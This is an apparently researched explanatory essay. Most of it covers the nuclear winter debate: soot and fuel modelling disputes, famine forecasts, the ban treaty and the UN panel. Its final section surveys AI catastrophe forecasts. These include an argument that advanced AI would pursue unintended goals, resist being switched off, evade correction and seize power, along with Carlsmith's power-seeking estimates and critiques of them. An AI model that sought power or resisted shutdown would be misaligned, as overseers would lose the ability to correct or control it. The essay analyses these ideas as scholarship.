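In 2007 Robock, Toon, Turco and three colleagues, several of them veterans of the first debate, used a modern climate model to study a much smaller war. One of the colleagues, Georgiy Stenchikov, had worked on the Soviet simulation of 1983. They supposed that India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-size bombs (15 kilotons each) over the other's cities. They noted that the 100 bombs had less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's arsenal. They estimated that the fires would put 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere. In their model the soot cooled the world by 1.25 °C on average for three to four years, and by more than 0.5 °C for a decade.

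Later studies of the same war have reached opposite conclusions about whether it would seriously harm the climate. They differ mainly on what a bombed city contains, how it would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

### Where the 5 Tg came from and what it did

Toon's group estimated the soot from population density, the amount of fuel per person and the area burned. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), a retired atmospheric scientist's comparison of the rival studies, the group had little data on fuel in South Asian cities, so it halved figures from richer countries. The group assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, the area burned at Hiroshima, and that rain would remove a fifth of the soot.

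These assumptions imply a great deal of fuel. A hundred such fires would cover 1,300 square kilometres, so 5 Tg of soot is 3.8 kilograms per square metre burned. Robock and Zambri assumed that 1.6 per cent of the fuel in the Japanese cities of 1945 became soot. At that rate, with a fifth of the soot lost to rain, each square metre would need about 300 kilograms of fuel, three times what TTAPS assumed for inner cities. Nobody has measured this figure, but it may be reasonable because the bombs in this scenario fall on the most crowded districts of very large cities.

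In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues repeated the scenario with a model that included the deep ocean, sea ice and the chemistry of the ozone layer. They placed the 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up and simulated the climate for 26 years. Rain removed 28 per cent of the soot, mostly in the first few weeks. Sunlight heated the rest, and within a month the thickest part had risen to between 50 and 60 kilometres.

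The soot that remained cut the sunlight absorbed at the ground by about 8 per cent. The world cooled by 1.1 °C in the first year and by 1.6 °C in the fifth, and it was still 1.1 °C colder after ten years. In years 20 to 23, after sunlight had recovered, temperatures were still 0.25 to 0.5 °C below normal, because the upper ocean had lost so much heat and sea ice had spread. Heat from the soot also sped up the reactions that destroy ozone, and the world had a fifth to a quarter less ozone from the second year to the fifth.

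By then three climate models had simulated 5 Tg of soot from this war. The maximum cooling was similar in all three, but the soot lasted much longer in some than in others. After ten years, 1.1 Tg was left in the model that Mills and colleagues used, about 0.5 Tg in the 2007 model and roughly 0.1 Tg in a third model, run by a separate group in 2013.

### Simulations of a war between the United States and Russia

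Toon and others estimated that a much larger war, in which the United States and Russia used 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, would produce 180 Tg of soot. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov rounded this down to 150 Tg for a simulation in 2007. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues repeated the simulation with a newer model in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019).

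In both simulations the world cooled by more than 7 °C on average within a year, and summer temperatures fell below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. For the first six months, only 30 to 40 per cent of normal sunlight reached the ground. In the newer model, soot particles could stick together, and they grew to more than ten times the fixed size used in the older one. Larger particles fall faster, so after ten years less than 2 Tg of soot remained, compared with 19 Tg in the older simulation.

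The close match in temperature is weaker evidence than it looks. Soot in the 2019 simulation absorbed more than twice as much light per gram as in the 2007 one, for which the modellers had reduced the figure to allow for dust and organic matter. But temperatures in the newer model responded less to a given loss of sunlight, which offset some of the difference. Both simulations also assumed that 150 Tg of soot would reach the upper atmosphere and calculated only its effects.

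### Los Alamos burns a suburb

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, tried to calculate how much smoke would rise, which the others had assumed. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they simulated the fireball, the fire and the rising smoke, then put the resulting soot into a climate model.

They kept the war between India and Pakistan but used a suburb of Atlanta as the target. According to Hess, they had data on its buildings and vegetation, and they were reluctant to target a foreign city because they worked for a weapons laboratory. Their critics identified the place as the neighbourhood of a country club.

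A hundred of these fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, close to the earlier 5 Tg. But most of it stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 per cent within two months. The team found no nuclear winter in any simulation, and any statistically significant effect on global temperature ended within five years.

Reisner and his colleagues also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed where Mills's group had put it, and got results similar to those of the earlier studies. This shows that the two groups disagreed because of the soot they put into the model. It was not an independent check on the climate physics, because both groups used versions of the same climate model.

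### The argument over fuel and firestorms

In a 2019 comment on the Los Alamos study, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen calculated that the simulated suburb had only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre in the 13 square kilometres around the target, and 9.1 over the whole 100 square kilometres. Under a rule drawn from the fires of the Second World War, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms per square metre, a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings in that area alight at once, and wind below 3.6 metres per second. They added that the Los Alamos team had simulated dry, stable air and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, although the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

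In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) agreed that no firestorm had formed. They argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities anyway, because most buildings there are concrete. Concrete doesn't burn, and when the blast knocks it down, the rubble cuts off air from anything underneath. They defended the short simulation by arguing that paper and other light materials burn first and send up most of the soot that can reach high altitudes.

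They also ran the fire model with more fuel. Hess reports that raising the fuel from about 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre roughly doubled the soot, but raising it to about 720 increased the soot only sixfold because the fire ran short of oxygen. In the run with the most fuel, air rushed inwards and rose at nearly 180 metres per second, which the team did regard as a firestorm. Their model could therefore produce a firestorm, but only with far more fuel than they had given the suburb.

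The Los Alamos team called their soot total an upper bound because they assumed that all the burned fuel became soot, whereas real fires convert a few per cent at most. This assumption is less generous than it sounds, because only about 4 per cent of the available fuel became soot. Each simulated area held about 0.91 Tg of fuel, at 9.1 kilograms per square metre, and each fire produced 0.037 Tg of soot. A fire that burned all the fuel and turned 4 per cent of it into soot would give the same total.

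A city's fuel load is hard to estimate even after the city has burned. One simulation of the Hamburg firestorm used about 26 kilograms per square metre, less than the supposed minimum for a firestorm. Toon's group cites estimates of 120 to 470 for wood alone, depending on how densely each block was built. Averaging over streets and open ground may explain part of the gap. But if estimates for Hamburg can differ by a factor of five or more, those for Karachi or Mumbai should have wide margins of error.

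### Why damp air matters

The critics' objection to assuming dry air has held up well. Water vapour condensing in a rising plume releases heat, which keeps the plume rising. Without this heat, a plume in the tropics would have to be at least 60 °C hotter than the surrounding air at a height of one kilometre to reach the stratosphere. Simulated firestorm plumes have had less than half that temperature difference, but in moist air they do reach the stratosphere.

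In *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, Redfern, Lundquist, Toon and colleagues (2020) varied the weather over simulated fires two and four kilometres in radius. Humidity had the largest effect on how high the smoke rose, and stronger winds kept it lower. Because their fire model was designed for wildfires, they had to use logging debris as fuel, at 13 kilograms per square metre. None of the fires became a firestorm, and the model could not simulate rain removing smoke.

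That last omission matters because damp air also produces rain. Reisner's team agreed that the effect of condensation needed more research, but noted that rain might remove more soot than the fifth that Mills's group had expected to lose. Plumes rise higher in moist simulations, so dry simulations are a poor basis for ruling out a nuclear winter, but the higher plumes don't establish how much soot would reach that height.

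### Livermore gets both answers

The most informative study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020), came from the weapons laboratory at Livermore and simulated the same 100 explosions with different amounts of fuel. When 10 kilograms burned per square metre, the soot stayed low, soon disappeared and had no effect on the average global climate. When 160 kilograms burned per square metre, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled, by 1 to 1.5 °C according to ZME Science.

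| Study | Fuel (kg per m²) | Firestorm | Height of soot | Greatest global cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | 126 to 945 | Assumed | Placed at 9 to 13.5 km, rose above 50 km | 1.6 °C | More than 25 years |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | 1.4 at the target, 9.1 overall | No | Mostly below 9 km | Much smaller | Up to 5 years |
| Wagman and colleagues, 2020, less fuel | 10 | No | Troposphere | None | None |
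| Wagman and colleagues, 2020, more fuel | 160 | Assumed | Stratosphere | 1 to 1.5 °C | About 4 years |

The fuel range in the first row is the estimate by Toon's group for the 50 leading targets in India and Pakistan. The durations are not strictly comparable, because Mills and colleagues give the duration of the cooling, while the Livermore team's 4 years is for the loss of sunlight. The Livermore team noted, however, that earlier studies put the loss of sunlight at 8 to 15 years.

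One weapons laboratory had thus reproduced each side's main result by changing the fuel and the weather. When the Livermore team left the heat from condensation out of its simulation, the soot gathered at 8 kilometres instead of about 15.

Their study doesn't settle which case is realistic, because they set the heat and smoke of each fire in advance, using Hiroshima and Hamburg as guides, rather than calculating whether a modern city would burn that way. They called it a worst case to assume that all 100 explosions would start such fires, since Nagasaki had no firestorm. Reisner reported in a 2019 seminar that his recent simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles or Chicago had not produced a firestorm.

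Hiroshima gives some support to the higher plumes. Its smoke reached at least 11.3 kilometres after an explosion about the same size as those in all these studies. But that is the height of the cloud's top, not of most of the soot, and Hiroshima was largely built of wood.

### New climate simulations

Recent studies have used other climate models and intermediate amounts of soot. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, published by Cheung, Kushner and colleagues in December 2025, reports simulations with a Canadian model that nobody had used for this purpose before. The simulations put between 12 and 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia in January, as might happen if the two countries used only part of their arsenals.

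Injecting 12 Tg of soot cooled the simulated world for years, but the first summer was about 0.4 °C warmer than normal. The soot heated the air, which sent extra infrared radiation down to the ground. With 24 Tg, the first summer was about 0.1 °C cooler than normal. Doubling the soot more than tripled the cooling in years 6 to 15, from 0.17 to 0.62 °C, because a larger share of it rose high enough to stay in the atmosphere that long.

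These results cast some doubt on the idea that climate modellers agree once the soot input is known. Cheung's group injected 12 Tg of soot at the same height as Mills's group, but no more than 2 Tg was ever above about 15 kilometres at one time. In the Mills group's simulation, 3.6 Tg out of 5 stayed aloft. Weak winter sunlight over Russia and the northern United States may account for much of the difference, since sunlight lifts the smoke. The Canadian model also represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable with more than about 40 Tg of soot. The summer warming needs confirmation from other models before anyone relies on it.

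In a 2026 paper, Ranjithkumar and colleagues simulated a nuclear conflict in Eastern Europe. Robock and colleagues list it with the Livermore study and others as work by several groups that found similar effects from similar amounts of smoke. The listed studies are less independent than they sound, because they include the 2014 study, which Robock and Toon co-wrote.

### A review without a forecast

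The US Congress called for an independent review in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The review covered everything from the explosions to the effects on harvests and economies, except radioactive fallout, which Congress had left out. In a first phase, the committee used classified information to examine computer models of the fires' emissions.

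The committee proposed four scenarios for future modellers to study: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, a war involving 400 warheads, a war between regional powers involving 150, and a single explosion. It assumed that a country would use about half its weapons and keep the rest to deter others. Many older studies had imagined far larger wars. Toon's group expected 4,400 warheads to produce 180 Tg of soot. At the same amount per warhead, 2,000 would produce about 80 Tg, and less if many of them struck missile silos in open country.

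The committee ran no model of its own and did not say how any of the four wars would affect the climate. Its members considered knowledge of the climate system "relatively robust", but they had much less confidence in what is known about how governments would use the weapons, how the fires would behave and how societies would respond. Because uncertainty builds up from one step to the next, they concluded in the National Academies report that nobody could give precise outcomes for a particular war. The National Research Council's 1985 committee had published numbers despite many of the same gaps in knowledge.

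People have read the new report differently. Robock and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the question was "no longer whether nuclear war could produce severe environmental effects" but how to model them better. This agrees with the committee about what would happen once enough soot was in the stratosphere, but goes further than the committee did on whether a given war would put that much there.

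The committee asks for research on every step from war plans to food supplies. Fire is one of the steps it found especially uncertain, and there it asks for maps of the fuel in cities, models that work among buildings and rubble, and measurements of smoke from burning suburbs. It recommends that climate modellers try a range of heights for the smoke instead of choosing one. It also proposes projects in which several groups give their models the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. If the Los Alamos and Livermore teams both simulated the same square kilometre of Mumbai in the same weather, they could find out how much of their disagreement comes from the fire models.

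### Do the findings follow the employer?

The historian Andrew Ross thinks the disagreement has as much to do with institutions as with fuel. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that nuclear war would probably cause severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have criticised those findings. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy built around the ability to strike first, which a nuclear winter would make self-defeating.

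Ross also complains that the laboratories' scientists have not collaborated with the university researchers, who learn of the laboratories' projects from conferences and publications. The laboratory scientists call these researchers "the nuclear winter community", as though they themselves were studying a different subject. In 2023 a Los Alamos scientist, Manvendra Dubey, told the National Academies committee that the work had implications for national security and that scientists should therefore be "very even handed". Ross takes this as a preference for mild estimates, though Dubey may simply have been asking for balance.

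The record only partly fits Ross's pattern. Ross cites the Los Alamos study but not Livermore's 2020 study, which found that soot from 100 firestorms would reach the stratosphere and cool the Earth. An internal Livermore study had also found severe cooling in 1983. In the Los Alamos simulations of 1985, smoke stayed in the air for longer, which made the forecast worse. Thompson and Schneider, who reduced the forecast to "nuclear autumn", worked at a civilian research centre.

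The scientists who find severe effects have commitments too. Robock or Toon helped write the main studies of 2007, 2014 and 2019, and Mills and colleagues ended their abstract by saying that the results should motivate the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Ross accepts that neither side has been politically neutral and that criticism of the civilian scientists is not always dubious. Knowing who paid for a study is a good reason to check its assumptions, and a reader who checked those of the Los Alamos study would soon find that it modeled a lightly built suburb, but finding out how much fuel there is in Lahore requires a survey of its buildings.

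His complaint about the lack of collaboration is valid whatever the laboratories' motives, and it has become more pressing. The National Academies committee wants the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, to coordinate the mapping of urban fuel. Robock and colleagues say that American researchers outside the laboratories cannot get funding to study the effects of nuclear war from key federal agencies, including some that used to fund research on the effects of climate change.

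## Famine forecasts, the ban treaty and public opinion

Between 1994 and 2006 scientists published almost nothing on nuclear winter. When they returned to the subject, they warned of famine rather than freezing, and their main audience was in countries without nuclear weapons. Their forecasts were part of the case for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty has been joined by 75 countries, none of which has nuclear weapons.

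### Why interest collapsed

Scouras and colleagues found that the number of publications on nuclear winter peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987 and reached zero in the mid-1990s. They suggest four reasons for the decline: the Cold War ended, nobody agreed on what governments should do, the science remained uncertain, and officials could dismiss the theory as political. They give the most weight to the end of the Cold War.

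The dates only partly support that choice. Publications had already fallen by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Relations between the superpowers were improving by then, but modellers had also done the most obvious work, and "nuclear autumn" had made the forecast less alarming. Scouras and colleagues acknowledge that the end of the Cold War can't explain why officials stayed uninterested after India, Pakistan and North Korea built up their arsenals.

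Uncertainty and politics explain the timing even less well, because both were at their height in the mid-1980s, when Washington was increasing its research budget. They better explain why nobody in government revived the subject later. The lack of an acceptable policy probably mattered throughout, since an official who believed the theory but rejected deep arms cuts could do little with it. Sagan's failed forecast for Kuwait, which isn't among the four reasons, may also have contributed, but it came in the same year as the Soviet collapse, so their effects are hard to separate.

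When research resumed, much of the money came from outside the American government. A Swiss government task force and a Swedish physicians' group each paid for a study. In 2017 a programme manager at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, phoned Alan Robock about climate intervention. Robock asked whether the foundation would also pay for work on nuclear winter. According to Robock and colleagues, the resulting grant and its renewal in 2020 had produced 18 journal articles by 2023.

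### From freezing to famine

Robock and colleagues feared for the harvests, as SCOPE had in 1985, if a war were fought with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, the scenario that restarted the research in 2007. Such a war would not freeze the ground in summer, and they wrote that it "would not be nuclear winter".

The new studies suited a different audience. Sagan had tried to persuade two governments to give up most of the weapons they relied on. Governments without nuclear weapons had nothing to give up, and according to the studies, their people might starve because of a war between two distant countries.

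The most complete forecast came in 2022, from a team that included Robock and Toon and was led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. It appeared five years after the ban treaty, so diplomats had to rely on earlier, narrower studies, such as those on rice in China and on maize and soybeans in the American Midwest.

Xia's team ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. They fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the ocean conditions into a fisheries model. They assumed that other crops would fail at the same rate as those four, and that livestock would decline with their pasture and feed. They also assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that international trade in food would stop. They then calculated how many calories each country would have in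 the second year.

To turn calories into deaths, the team supposed that each country would feed as many people as it could at the minimum needed for normal activity, on average 1,911 kilocalories a day, and give the rest nothing:

*share of people fed = calories available per person ÷ calories needed per person*

A country with half the calories it needed would therefore feed half its people. This is a counting method, not a prediction of how any government would behave. If food were shared equally, a small shortage would leave many people thinner but alive, while a very large one would kill nearly everybody.

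| Soot | War | Killed directly | Fall in crop calories | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| 47 Tg | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

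The last column covers the case in which people eat half the grain now fed to animals. The team based its estimates on the world of 2010, with 6.7 billion people, and did not subtract those the bombs would kill.

### Which assumptions produce the deaths

In the smallest war, which produces 5 Tg of soot, most of the projected deaths result from the assumption that trade stops. Xia's team also calculated that if trade stopped without any war or soot, about 5 per cent of the world's people, or some 350 million, would lack food. This is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg case, because in that case diverting animal feed to people more than makes up for the poorer harvest. If countries shared food evenly, everyone could eat enough in the 5 Tg case without giving up any livestock.

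The danger is still real. Governments do restrict exports when harvests fail, and a 7 per cent fall would exceed any drop in the United Nations' records, which go back to 1961. But the figure of 255 million is mainly a forecast of how exporters would behave, which a climate model can't predict.

Survivors' choices make the greatest difference in the middle of the range of soot scenarios. With 47 Tg of soot, 2.5 billion people are forecast to go without food if trade stops. That number would fall to zero if people ate all the grain meant for livestock, wasted no food at home and shared everything equally across the world, though nobody expects such cooperation after a nuclear war.

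In the largest war, cooperation would help much less. The world's food supply in 2010 was about 2,855 kilocalories per person a day. The 150 Tg case cuts this by 77 per cent, to about 650, roughly a third of what people need. Billions would go hungry however fairly the survivors divided the food. Australia is one of the few exceptions, because its wheat does comparatively well in the model and it has few people to feed. Martin made a similar argument about Tasmania in the 1980s.

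The team left out some factors that would make matters worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts and extra ultraviolet light. It also left out some that would help, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight. It used one climate model and one crop model, and simulated each of the larger wars only once. For the 5 Tg war, an earlier study with several crop models found losses of about 12 per cent in the worst year, so Xia's crop model doesn't seem to overestimate them. This comparison doesn't test the soot figures, which the team took from the studies that the Los Alamos group disputes.

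Accounts of the famine forecasts often gave death tolls without the war scenarios behind them. The study's summary states that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan. That figure applies only to the 37 and 47 Tg cases, in which the two countries use 250 or 500 weapons of 100 kilotons. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, contrasts the 2 billion with the milder findings of Reisner's team at Los Alamos, although that team had simulated a smaller war, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* opens with "even a small conflict" and soon cites 5 billion people "on the brink of death". That figure comes from the largest war, though the article does call it a worst case.

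### Three conferences and a treaty

Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. More than 100 countries attended each one. Robock and the physician Ira Helfand presented the famine research in Oslo. Robock presented it again in Nayarit, and Michael Mills, who led the 2014 climate study, presented it in Vienna. Delegates also heard from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

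Austria, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa and other states then obtained a mandate from the UN General Assembly to negotiate a ban. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that by 2023 had 650 partner organisations in 110 countries, pressed governments to support the ban. Robock spoke to the negotiators about climate on 27 June 2017. Ten days later, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and its director, Beatrice Fihn, described soot, cooling and failed crops in the Nobel lecture.

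Robock and colleagues say that their work "helped lead to" the treaty. They were present at each stage, and they report that many diplomats learned at the conferences that a distant war could harm their own countries. But they are judging their own influence, and they quote no diplomat who says the forecasts changed a government's position. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped organise the Vienna conference, was one of the reviewers of their article. He was well placed to correct mistakes about the negotiations, but he had worked for the same cause.

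Other influences could have produced much of the result without a climate model. The International Committee of the Red Cross had argued since 2010 that no aid organisation could cope with a nuclear explosion in a city, which is true even of a single bomb. Many poorer countries had long wanted the nuclear powers to disarm. ICAN persuaded governments to attend, and a few determined states did the diplomatic work. The treaty's preamble doesn't mention nuclear winter, though it does mention food security, the environment, the hibakusha (survivors of the atomic bombings) and the people harmed by nuclear tests.

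A Hiroshima survivor can describe what one bomb did to one city, and nobody can dismiss that account by saying the model was wrong. But such testimony gives a government in Africa or Latin America no particular reason to fear a war in South Asia, and the famine forecasts did. They probably strengthened the case for a treaty that other arguments had already made possible. Because of those other arguments, a lower estimate of soot would weaken the case without destroying it. Sagan's threshold had no comparable independent support, so a lower estimate could undermine it entirely.

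### What the ban has and has not changed

The treaty bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, stationing them on their territory, or helping anyone else do these things. It came into force in January 2021. According to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), it had 75 members by the end of its first review conference on 4 December 2026, and another 26 countries had signed but not yet joined.

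Nearly all of the ban treaty's members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ban also forbids them to host such weapons, assist with them or rely on threats to use them, and it commits them to helping victims. At the review conference, members agreed on help for communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

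The treaty hasn't removed any warheads, because it binds only the countries that join and all nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out. According to Robock and colleagues, those states have also encouraged their allies to ignore it. Meanwhile, the older system of arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. The latest review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document, as the previous two had.

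Supporters expect the ban to work slowly, by making the weapons less respectable. Robock and colleagues credit awareness of nuclear winter with helping to prevent nuclear war, but admit they don't know how to measure its effect. Some of their evidence is weak. They say a 2022 declaration by the G20 group of large economies refers indirectly to nuclear winter, but the passage they quote says only that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons is "inadmissible". A better example came that October, when Pakistan's ambassador to the United States warned of a nuclear winter while discussing the conflict over Kashmir.

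### What the public knows

Most Americans in the 1980s already expected a nuclear war to be ruinous. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich and his colleague John Doble reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1984 that 89 per cent thought an all-out war would have no winner and would completely destroy both superpowers. And 83 per cent agreed that nobody could be certain life on Earth would continue afterwards. The effect of Sagan's campaign on these answers can't be separated from that of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that about 100 million Americans watched three weeks after the Washington conference. But the answers do suggest that the campaign had few people left to persuade that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

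Forty years later, few people knew of the theory. In January 2023 Paul Ingram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 3,000 people online, half in Britain and half in the United States. Only 3.2 per cent of the British group and 7.5 per cent of the American group said they had heard about nuclear winter from current media or culture. Slightly more, 5.4 and 9 per cent, remembered it from the 1980s.

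Ingram then tested whether learning about nuclear winter changed support for nuclear retaliation. All participants read fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine, then said whether the West should respond with nuclear weapons. Half of each national group had first seen graphics summarising the famine study by Xia's team. Overall, fewer than one in five supported nuclear retaliation. Among those who had seen the graphics, support was 16 per cent lower in the United States and 13 per cent lower in Britain. It was about a third lower among British Conservatives and American Democrats, whose parties were then in power.

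These are relative reductions. Only about a fifth of people were supportive to begin with, so a fall of 13 to 16 per cent is about three percentage points. With some 750 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten in either country. Support fell in both countries, which makes a small real effect more likely, but the results for party supporters are based on even fewer people.

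The experiment also measured people's opinions about an imaginary war, in which they would make no decisions, minutes after they saw the graphics. It can't show whether the effect would last or whether a president would react the same way. Defenders of deterrence would worry about lower support for retaliation, because an attacker who saw such results might expect no response. RAND had a similar worry in 1985 about American promises to NATO.

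### The United Nations panel

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution to commission its first broad study since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war. In its disarmament committee, 144 countries had voted for the proposal and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom had voted against it, according to OHS Career's *UN seeks nuclear update*. The panel conducting the study must examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale, over the following days, weeks and decades, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

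The secretary-general appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025, and they include people from both sides of the smoke dispute. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked on the 1983 Soviet simulation, and Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos. Another member works at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The panel requires university and laboratory scientists to work together, which Ross had complained they didn't do.

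The panel first met in September 2025. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told diplomats the next month that it had formed three working groups. One covers blast, fire, radiation and climate, another covers the direct effects on people, farming and ecosystems, and the third covers the wider damage to economies and governments. Cetto (2025) said in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* that the members would determine where scientists agree and where they need more research.

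One panel member, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters after the first meeting that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. Few of the modellers would defend that claim, since people survive even the largest war that Xia's team modelled. The governments that voted against the panel will find its report easy to dismiss if it seems to start from such a conclusion.

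On 30 April 2026 the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York, during the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Speakers cited research suggesting that even a limited war could cause severe atmospheric effects and food shortages, and campaigners asked for regular contact with the panel. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) does not mention anyone raising the dispute over smoke. The UN also scheduled a session in Geneva on the panel for 14 September.

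The General Assembly will consider the final report in 2027. It will have to give either uncertain numbers, like the National Research Council's 1985 report, or no forecast, like the National Academies' 2025 report.

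## How AI catastrophe is projected and what critics say

The United Nations panel has to decide how much to forecast about a war nobody has seen. People who warn of an AI catastrophe face the same decision, but without a climate model to help them. They usually use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems far more capable than today's.

Scientists understand the end of nuclear winter's causal chain best, because they can calculate the cooling from an assumed amount of soot in the stratosphere. For AI, the beginning of the chain is clearer, since researchers can measure what current systems do. Nobody has equations for how a very capable system would come to kill or disempower people, so forecasters rely on conceptual arguments, expert opinion, extrapolated trends and stories.

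### An argument from how AI is trained

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone once it far surpassed human abilities. Developers adjust billions of numbers until such a system's outputs score well, rather than programming its behaviour directly, and many different goals could lead to the same scores. The system may therefore pursue something nobody intended, much as evolution selected people for having children and produced people who use contraception.

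Whatever its goal, a sufficiently capable AI could use the matter and energy that people need to live, and it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win. They compare it to chess, where an amateur can expect to lose to a strong program without foreseeing its moves. They add that developers would get only one attempt, because nobody could correct a system after it had won.

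The argument gives good reasons to think that training could produce unintended goals, but weaker reasons to be nearly certain that those goals would be incompatible with human survival. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect and retrain what they produce. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that corrections made to weak systems may fail in a system strong enough to evade them. Experiments on weak systems can't settle whether this is true, because the claim is about what changes when systems become strong.

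### Probabilities from judgement

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke a similar argument into six steps in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which also funded nuclear winter research. He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened: people would be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically (65 per cent); they would have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent); making it safe would be much harder than making it attractive to use (40 per cent); some systems would seek power in damaging ways (65 per cent); humanity would permanently lose control as a result (40 per cent); and this would be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

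*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05*

This looks like the soot equation, but none of the six factors is a physical quantity that can be measured. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers of the report gave estimates from 0.00002 per cent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Soares), a nearly four-million-fold range, compared with Levi and Rothman's eightyfold range for the smoke from a nuclear war.

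Surveying more people has not produced consistent estimates. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Other respondents were asked only about the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so either the wording affected the answers or the two groups differed by chance.

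Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists figures of 99.99 per cent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and about 20 per cent from Elon Musk. Some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 per cent, but has also said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

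In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people forecasting extinction from AI have neither a record of similar cases nor a tested theory, so they can rely only on judgement. A forecaster's good record on elections or wars doesn't show that they can judge very rare events. Two forecasters who put the chance of such an event at 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent may look equally accurate for decades.

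Estimates of the risk from advanced AI depend largely on what it is compared with. The record of earlier inventions suggests a low risk, because none of them wiped out humanity, but the arrival of a more capable species suggests a higher one, because humans have driven other animals to extinction. Neither group of cases, which statisticians would call a reference class, clearly includes a machine that people design and can test.

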